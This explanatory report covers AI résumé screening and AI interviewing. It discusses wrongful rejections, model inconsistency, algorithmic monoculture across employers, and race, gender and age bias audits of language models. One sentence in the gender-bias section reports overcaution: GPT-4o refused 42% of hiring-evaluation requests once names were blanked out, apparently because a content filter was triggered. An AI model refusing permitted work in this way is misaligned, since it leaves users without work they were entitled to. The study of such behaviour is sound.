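In every row, 180 of the wrongful rejections are due to scarcity and the rest to error. A qualified person learns almost nothing about the quality of a screen from one rejection, since even a perfect screen rejects nine in ten qualified applicants. But over ten applications, a qualified applicant has a 65% chance of at least one interview if every employer uses a perfect screen, and only an 18% chance if they all use lotteries.

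The example also shows that leniency can hurt qualified applicants, because each unqualified person who gets through takes one of the 20 places. This doesn't apply to a screen with no limit on places, such as a knock-out rule or a fixed cut-off score. An employer using such a screen can't justify rejecting a qualified person on the grounds that places were limited.

### What an employer would have to measure

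An employer could work out its screen's error rate only if it knew which of the 1,000 applicants were qualified, including the 980 it rejected. In practice, it learns only how the people it hired turned out. If they do well, the employer knows that the screen let some good people through, but it doesn't know how the people it didn't hire would have done.

The employer could test its screen by interviewing a random sample of the applicants it rejected. If the screen were perfect, about nine in a sample of 50 would be qualified, because 180 of the 980 rejected applicants are. The employer would then compare that 18% with the share of qualified people among those who passed. A large gap would mean that the screen works and the problem is a shortage of places, while no gap would mean that it does no better than a lottery. With a sample of 50, the 18% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage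 points either way. The sample would also require more than twice as many interviews as the employer had planned, which is probably why few employers do this. Even then, the interviews wouldn't show who would do the job well. To learn that, the employer would have to hire some of the people its software had rejected.

Recruiters' impressions are a poor measure of how often AI tools reject good candidates. According to the headline of CV-Library's report on nearly 500 British recruiters, one in three admit that AI tools filter out top talent. Recruiters can only know this if they come across a rejected candidate some other way, so those who never look at the rejections have nothing to report. A recruiter who has lost one good candidate in five years can also give the same answer as one who loses one a week. The headline gives no figure for how many good candidates the recruiters themselves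 had overlooked.

### Testing the software on known answers

Researchers can avoid the missing-data problem by writing applications whose merits they already know. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, did this for 14 jobs in India, including software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. For each job they generated a résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variants by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Four open-weight large language models, which anyone can download and run, evaluated each of the 210 résumés 20 times.

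When the researchers asked for a check against a list of qualifications, every model reliably detected additions, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best at detecting missing requirements, found 87% of them, and MiniMax-M3, the worst, found 26%. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for one software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. It still shortlisted every version of that résumé every time when asked for a yes or no.

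These mistakes favour unqualified applicants, so they are not themselves wrongful rejections. But they cause wrongful rejections when places are limited, as the 20-place example shows.

Other errors were arbitrary. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. The models also used the 100-point scale differently. The score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dana, the payroll applicant who scored 66, would be above the line for MiniMax-M3 and below it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that changed models but kept its old cut-off could unintentionally change which applicants pass.

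The audit shows that some models are unfit to screen applicants on their own, at least with the instructions these researchers gave them. It does not give an error rate for commercial products, which may use other models and add their own checks. The résumés were clean text, so the test left out parsing mistakes like the one that lost Dana's table. No recruiters judged the same 210 résumés, so the audit can't show whether a person would have done better. The 15 experts who reviewed the material agreed with the answer key 81% of the time on average, so some of its answers are open to dispute.

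Two other studies support the finding of inconsistency. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that publicly available AI systems gave unstable ratings when they re-evaluated the same résumé, and that some struggled to tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single AI judgement of each résumé with an exchange between an AI agent acting for the applicant and another acting for the employer. The two methods could pass similar numbers of applications but choose different ones, and some selections changed on a second run. An employer that checks only how many people pass would miss these differences.

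### How reliable recruiters are

Recruiters are also inconsistent. In the Monash experiment, their scores varied with the time of day and predicted applicants' later success in the job market much less well than the AI's did. Hoffman and colleagues (2018), cited by Roy and colleagues, linked managers' exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations with shorter stays in the job among the people hired. The managers presumably thought the test had underrated those candidates.

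*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment with 36,862 applicants, in which one group went through ordinary résumé screening and the other had a structured video interview with an AI. Of the candidates who reached the final interview, with a human, 54% from the AI group passed, compared with 34% from the résumé group. Five months later, 23% of applicants in the AI group had new jobs, compared with 18% in the résumé group.

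That large advantage comes only partly from better judgement. An interview gives an employer more information than a résumé, whoever conducts it. It also takes effort, so the people who complete one are likely to be keener. The fairest reading is that an AI interview is better than a quick look at a résumé, which is what most applicants would otherwise get.

The claim that a person would have kept the rejected applicant is strongest when the software makes a mistake anyone could see. A recruiter who opened Dana's CV would notice the table at once. The claim is weakest for close decisions between plausible candidates, where recruiters disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments.

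### A field experiment on AI interviewers

The best evidence on replacing recruiters with AI in interviews comes from Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an experiment in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

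The AI was a voice agent that interviewed applicants by telephone and could ask follow-up questions. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, and every applicant who completed the interview was invited to take a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

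| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still employed a month later. None of these differences is plausibly due to chance. In a survey, 61% of the firm's own recruiters had expected AI interviews to be of lower quality, and only 15% had expected them to lead to more offers. This is another reason to be careful with recruiters' opinions of AI.

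The result bears on wrongful rejection because the firm had no fixed number of places. Recruiters made an offer to anyone they judged good enough, and the client companies needed a continuous supply of staff. Among people who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by AI were still employed a month after starting, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a human. If recruiters had merely lowered their standards for people the AI had interviewed, that group should have had a higher dropout rate. It seems that the human interviews had caused the firm to miss some adequate applicants.

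The transcripts suggest why. The AI covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 topics in the interview guide, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, twice the share of the human ones. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent but still responsive to each applicant. They also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Part of the effect may be due to the recruiters, who knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored those interviews slightly higher, but relied less on them and more on the language test.

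Recruiters also differed widely in how often they made offers. Those who made offers more often after human interviews also tended to do so after AI interviews (the correlation between the two rates was 0.87). Jabarian and Henkel caution that differences in local applicant pools and clients' needs could explain some of the variation. Some of it is probably also luck for applicants, because they cannot choose their recruiter.

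Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% picked the AI, whereas large majorities in polls prefer to meet a person. But the choice did not measure only which kind of interviewer applicants liked, because the AI was available immediately and a recruiter had to find a time. If applicants did not respond to the invitation, the AI telephoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, which may have swayed some answers. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores.

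About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. Recorded interviews put off far more people in the Monash experiment. The jobs and countries differ, but the contrast fits the idea that people mind recording answers with no one responding more than talking to an AI that replies.

The findings may not apply widely, because the study covered one firm hiring for one kind of entry-level work, in an industry with such high turnover that staying for a month counts as success. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from his own university, Jabarian says that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. He took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist in August 2025, after the study had ended, though the researchers had registered their plan in advance and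 the firm had no role in the analysis.

The larger limit is that the AI never rejected anyone; it only gathered information for people to use. The experiment therefore doesn't test software that discards applications unread, and a vendor can't rely on it to defend that practice.

### Ten rejections in a row

So far the comparison has been between one employer's software and that employer's recruiters. An applicant usually applies to many employers, so it also matters whether they make the same mistakes.

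Suppose each of ten employers has enough places for every qualified applicant but wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that a qualified person is rejected by all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same judgement, the chance is 20%. Most real cases fall in between. If two vendors each supply one judgement per applicant to five employers, and the vendors' mistakes are independent, the chance is 0.2², or 4%. With five vendors serving two employers each, it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

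If 1,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them, there will be about 2,000 wrongful rejections whether or not the employers judge independently. With independent judgements, the rejections are spread so widely that almost nobody receives ten. Under a single shared judgement, all ten employers reject the same 200 people, and none wrongly rejects the other 800. An employer that audited its own decisions would find the same 20% error rate either way.

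Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan argued that this reliance can harm employers as well as applicants, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking that is the same for every buyer.

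In an invented example of how this can go wrong, one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The software does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. The table gives the chance that each firm hires the outstanding candidate.

| Who ranks the candidates | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
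| Both use recruiters | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 buys the software | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both buy the software | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm 1 gains by buying the software. Firm 2 then does better by buying it too, with 42.5% rather than 40.5%. Both end up worse off than when they used recruiters, but neither gains by switching back alone. They have lost the second chance that independent recruiters give an overlooked candidate. If the first firm misses her, the second firm's recruiter makes a new assessment and prefers her to the remaining ordinary candidate 70% of the time. With shared software, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, where she is already ranked too low.

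Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whatever the accuracy of the recruiters, given two conditions. One is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The other concerns two independent rankings, π and σ, that disagree about who is best. On average, the first choice in a ranking must still be better than the second choice in the same ranking:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

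where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates that π places first and second, and σ₁ is the value of the one that σ places first.

The theorem proves that such a trap exists for some level of software accuracy, but not that real employers are in it. In the example, the harm disappears once the software places the outstanding candidate in its top two more than 88% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that overall welfare could fall in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to it. Employers can also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines how firms that see identical scores can take their rivals into account when choosing whom to interview, for instance by looking further down the list when other firms are competing for the top candidates.

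### Whether shared software leaves more people without work

Raghavan has since co-written a careful reply to the worry about applicants, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It points out that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank people. With 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people will go without a job, whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one need not mean rejection by all. Once the first firm has hired its top-ranked candidate, the runner-up is at the top of every other firm's list.

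On this view, the calculation of ten rejections in a row is misleading because it assumes that every employer has a fixed pass mark and enough jobs for everyone above it. Independent mistakes could let more people through only if there were more jobs for them to fill. Hedden and Raghavan's own, stronger objection to monoculture is that it wastes information. Many different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and give unfamiliar kinds of candidate a chance. A single algorithm that combined them all could do the same, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is feasible.

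The reply is right that shared software does not destroy jobs, but it can concentrate unemployment among the people ranked lowest. Suppose those 100 candidates compete for 90 temporary jobs every three months. With varied rankings, a different ten may miss out each time. With one fixed ranking, the same ten could be out of work for the whole year, possibly because of an error. Ten people who each spend a year unemployed are probably worse off than 40 who each spend three months, since long spells use up savings and make the next job harder to get. The total amount of unemployment is the same, so this harm does not show up in a model that counts only how many people go without work in a single round of hiring.

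Monoculture can also help the applicants whom employers like. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market and found that when all firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs with employers they preferred, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Sending many applications also helped less. When firms chose independently at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When every firm used the same model, they were about twice as likely. A shared model therefore reduces the disadvantage of having little time to apply, but also makes it harder to overcome a poor score by persistence.

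### How far different models agree

Employers that use different language models still get partly related judgements. Kim and colleagues had 20 models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They also rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More accurate models had more similar errors.

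The figure is probably somewhat too high, because whenever the human rating was mistaken, models that were right would all appear to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, in a simulation where 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen independently. Some of that 20% must have been poor candidates whom every competent recruiter would also have rejected.

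Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and again after the further training that makes it useful as an assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Further training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%.

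Half the candidates must lose a two-way choice, so ten independent coin tosses would exclude about 1% of them and ten identical models would exclude half. The 17.3% is therefore well above chance but far from complete agreement. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the models' improved ability to recognise better-qualified candidates, and a smaller part to shared bias, chiefly against older applicants. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more wrongful rejection, since better screens should agree more often. But when screens agree, an applicant rejected by mistake has fewer places left to try. The ten models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the figures may differ for the larger models that vendors can buy.

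### Different settings, similar results

Employers can reply that they configure the software themselves. Each writes its own job descriptions, sets its own weights and chooses its own cut-offs, so a rejection by one should be a poor predictor of another's decision.

Every employer with the same parser starts from the same faulty reading of Dana's CV, but the weight each gives to software skills changes how much the error lowers her score. She loses 15 points at an employer that gives those skills a weight of 0.3, but only 5 at one that gives them 0.1.

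The best test of the reply uses real applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. Pymetrics built a model for each client, using the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, so the configuration was fairly thorough.

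The models still tended to reject the same people. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. On average, the software did not recommend about 42% of applications. If each decision had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions and about one in 6,000 for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison using each position's rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict.

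The researchers then looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is suggestive, but it does not show that the shared vendor caused the whole difference. The experiment's designers made the invented applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and recruiters deciding independently would still tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics records measure correlated rejection rather than correlated error, because they do not show how many of the rejected people were qualified.

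Another part of the study partly supports the employers' reply. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so a person rejected by several employers could in principle succeed by applying elsewhere. But people apply for jobs that suit them and are within reach. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs connected to an applicant's real choices, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

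Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies sharing a model would get the same score from both, though very few people did. A more common problem was that pymetrics reused each person's game results for any further application within 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache or a poor internet connection, every pymetrics client they applied to in that period would use that result, even if each client had carefully configured its own model.

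## Discrimination: unequal treatment and unequal results

An AI screen can make few mistakes overall and still make most of them about one group of applicants. People who call AI screening discriminatory may mean either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice selects a protected group at a markedly lower rate without adequate job-related justification. Researchers test for disparate treatment by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the result changes. They test for disparate impact by comparing the rates at which different groups pass. A program can do well on one test and badly on the other.

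### A tool that never sees age

Suppose the employer with the payroll vacancy uses software that has no record of anyone's age. It deducts ten points for a work history of more than 25 years and ten for a gap of more than a year. Hardly anyone under 40 can lose points for a long career. Gaps occur at any age, but they are probably more common among women who have raised children and people who have been ill.

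The deduction for long careers is disparate treatment if a manager asked for it to keep older people out, even if the data omits age, because career length is then a stand-in for age. If the manager only assumed that experienced people want more money, or the software derived the rule from records of past hires, nobody set out to treat older people differently, and the complaint is one of disparate impact.

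The employer then needs a job-related reason for the rule. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) tests any screening device by asking, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination. A ten-year gap might matter in payroll work because tax rules change, but it is hard to see why 25 years of running payrolls should count against an applicant.

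Screening software can learn to use a stand-in for a trait such as sex without being told to. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 press report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An employer that discovers such a rule can remove it, but giving every woman extra points to even out the results would mean treating applicants differently because of their sex.

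### Counting who passes

The usual measure of unequal results starts with each group's selection rate:

selection rate = members of the group who pass ÷ members of the group who apply.

The impact ratio compares two groups:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 120 of 400 men (30%) and 60 of 300 women (20%) pass a screen. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. For the ratio to reach 0.8, 72 women (24%) would have to pass instead of 60. The rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC is close to withdrawing, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

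The rule doesn't account for how many people applied. If 50% of men and 48% of women pass, the ratio is 0.96, well above the threshold. But with 10,000 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times, so something in the process almost certainly favours men slightly. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass at a small firm, the ratio is 0.67, below the threshold, but the difference is only one person. A careful auditor therefore reports both the ratio and a test of whether chance could explain the difference.

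An employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule at every stage of hiring but break it overall. If women pass the CV screen, the AI interview and the final interview at 90% of the men's rate each time, their overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. A vendor that supplies only the CV screen could truthfully report a ratio of 0.9.

Selection rates don't show what caused a gap. The men in the first example may have had more relevant experience, or the software may have marked women down for being women.

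### How a paired résumé audit works

A paired résumé audit separates those explanations by making the two applicants equally qualified. The steps are simple:

1. Write a résumé that suits a real vacancy.
2. Make a copy and change only the trait under test, usually by changing the name.
3. Submit both versions to the same employer, or to the same software with the same instructions.
4. Repeat with many vacancies and many names, so that associations with one particular name do not decide the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, draws on 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.
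5. Count the pairs in which only one version passed.

Pairs that get the same decision say nothing about which name did better. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-sounding name passes, c the number in which only the Black-sounding name passes, and n the total number of pairs, then

gap in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) ÷ n.

Economists developed the method by testing human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with white-sounding names in Boston and Chicago got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters, who later ran the 108-company experiment, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points when they compared applications for similar jobs at the same employer.

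### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, from a mix of firms similar to that in the 108-company experiment, and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers told each model to act as an HR manager and answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

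GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, returned a yes for only the white-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names. In the other 94% of pairs, the decision was the same for both names.

No later model showed a clear gap in that direction. In the table, a plus sign means an advantage for white-sounding or male names, and a minus sign means an advantage for Black-sounding or female names. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model.

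| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14, could be chance | +0.11, could be chance |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16, could be chance | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16, could be chance | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35, could be chance | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03, could be chance |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result |
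| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Seven of the thirteen later models still favoured Black-sounding names after correction for the number of models tested. The same correction left the race results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, and the gender result for Gemma-4-31B, too weak to rely on.

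The impact ratio for a given gap depends on how many applicants pass. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of all profiles, so its 2.12-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. The employers in Boston and Chicago called back so few people that a 3.2-point gap gave a ratio of 0.67. GPT-3.5-turbo looks worse when measured by rejections, because it rejected profiles with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names. Claude 3 Haiku passed only a quarter of the profiles in the gender test, roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women. That ratio of about 0.79, which disadvantaged men, is the only result in either test that would fall below four-fifths.

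The audit is good evidence that models can be biased in either direction. It is weaker evidence for a general change between generations, since GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers later overcorrected when training models against prejudice, and have since come closer to neutral. OpenAI's three successive models fit that explanation (+2.12, −0.61, −0.14), but the researchers did not test the cause. GPT-oss-120b also returned a yes for 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instructions were the same, so something other than the names must have differed between the two runs.

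A preference for Black-sounding or female names is also disparate treatment. An applicant who loses a place because of their name has the same complaint whichever group the preference favors, even though some people may welcome it as a way to offset prejudice elsewhere.

### Why other tests give different answers

Other researchers have found that current models tend to favour men. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models then estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

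One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, estimated $899 more for the male version in the recruiter role, but it favoured women by 1.85 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two teams changed different things. Keita and colleagues varied the wording as well as the name, title and pronouns. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

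A further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models separated the effect of masculine wording from that of a male name, title and pronouns. Masculine wording raised the salary estimate for every model in both roles, regardless of the name on the résumé. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns made no clear difference in either role, so its preference for the male version seems to come from the wording.

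That makes it harder to call the wording result bias. A technical lead may well earn more than a people manager, and a recruiter would be right to notice which job an applicant has held. But if men and women tend to describe the same work in different words, a program that rewards the masculine words will produce unequal results even if it doesn't use names. The models' results differed much more on race. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups showed a clear difference for GPT-3.5 and none did for Llama.

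Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with twelve pairs of Japanese names. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models scored female names 0.16 of a point higher on average, equivalent to an extra point for about one woman in six. Four models clearly favoured women, but Llama 3.3 70B did not. The preference for female names is evidently not limited to English or to American résumés.

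The same team tried telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender. This made little difference overall, and the gap for Llama grew. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the female advantage, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the blanked-out name triggered its content filter.

Older results may not describe current products. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported that three models favoured female names in only 11.1% of tests. These were embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. Some vendors still rank applicants this way, so the finding still has some relevance, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers yes or no.

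The instructions given to a model also affect its decisions, sometimes as much as the choice of model does. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

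Test results also depend on the form of the answer and on which signal of identity is tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study that reviews earlier name tests, describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical decisions. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a clear effect of the name after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated applications or ranked them changed the results about as much as the names did. The review also describes a test by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same identity changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, so a model that treats two names alike may still respond to a club membership or a pronoun.

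An employer therefore learns little from a general finding that AI favours men or women. It has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions, on the decision the software will make.

### Recruiters, software and both together

Paired audits compare applicants with the same qualifications, but qualifications vary in real applicant pools. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied real candidates on Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact potentially suitable candidates. From 2023, a program recommended 100 candidates to recruiters before they began searching, and they could view or skip these recommendations. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

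The researchers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so that 1 means equal chances.

| Who chose | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

The comparison between recruiters and the AI alone is fairly convincing. On the vacancies where recruiters looked at the AI's list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the people the recruiters finally contacted had a ratio of 0.85. The recruiters improved the balance when they picked from the list (0.79) and again when they later ran their own searches (0.88).

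The advantage of recruiters with AI over recruiters without it is less certain, because recruiters chose when to skip the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The AI's ratio was 0.70 across all vacancies and 0.71 on those where recruiters used it, which implies about 0.68 on the rest. The vacancies where they skipped the list were probably less favourable to women from the start, which could account for much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

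A low ratio here does not prove discrimination, because Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not, and few Danish electricians are women. But women were still under-represented among those contacted in 85% of job categories when the researchers looked only at CVs from the same line of work as the vacancy. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executives and board members, where women did better than men. The people contacted were only invited to consider a job, so the study measures who hears about vacancies, not whose applications fail.

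Jobindex had hidden names, photographs and gender from its recruiters since September 2021, but the results were still unequal. In the Japanese study, removing the name almost eliminated the gap, but only because the researchers had made everything else on the résumés identical. Real men and women have different job histories and describe them differently. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the program learned some of its preferences from the years when recruiters could still see names and faces.

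In the Monash experiment, by contrast, shortlists based on AI scoring included more women than recruiters' shortlists did. One of the two programs scored interview transcripts, while the other matched CVs to advertisements. Because their results differ, neither AI nor people can be called fairer to women in general.

### What name tests miss

Age and disability get much less attention than race and sex, though the harm may be as great. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments on human employers, published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against older and disabled candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. There is less evidence on software. In one 2024 study, adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it, although awards ought to help. Bone and colleagues also found a shared bias against older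 applicants among the models they tested.

Changing the name on an application would not reveal problems with how software handles the way an applicant writes or speaks. In another 2024 study that Keita and colleagues cite, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. In a spoken interview, software that transcribes one accent less accurately than another would mark the speaker down for words they never said. This is the same kind of fault as the one that lost Dana's table, but it would repeatedly affect people with the same accent.

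Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose a wider audit covering gender, age, place of residence, language and disability. In a trial with 100 invented candidates and five jobs, their ranking program's shortlist stayed much the same whichever trait they added to the résumés. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how good the ranking was gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings was for the neutral résumés, to which the researchers had added no trait. Some warnings in such an audit therefore don't reflect bias, and an auditor who reports only one measure can miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

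Nearly all of these tests also bypass the products that employers buy. Gao and colleagues, for example, sent short profiles straight to the models. A commercial system may parse the CV first, apply knock-out rules, combine several scores and then use the employer's cut-off, and any of these steps can enlarge or hide a small bias. Suppose a model takes one point off every woman's score and the cut-off is 70. If the scores of 100 women would otherwise be spread evenly from 1 to 100, the deduction causes one extra rejection. If the model tends to give round numbers and 20 women would otherwise score exactly 70, it causes 20.

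### Whether software is less biased than people

Vendors say that the alternative is recruiters, who are prejudiced too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. On the narrow question of whether a Black-sounding name makes an American applicant less likely to get an interview, the models released since 2024 did better in the paired audit than large American employers did in theirs.

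Buying the software would not necessarily make an employer fairer. The Jobindex program gave women worse odds than the recruiters did, and the tests of wording, disability and dialect found disadvantages that a name test would have missed. A biased program also applies the same preference to every applicant, while a biased recruiter affects only the applications they see and may have colleagues with other preferences.

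Redstone's argument that software is easier to audit than a manager is stronger, because Gao and colleagues could put 48,048 applications to each model in the race test alone. But outsiders can rarely get access to the finished product. Yashwant and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found bias testing widely absent in the industry, and a 2020 study that found vendors' claims about reducing bias often did not match any defensible definition of fairness. New York City now requires bias audits of some hiring software, but an audit goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, as the shifts between OpenAI's versions suggest.

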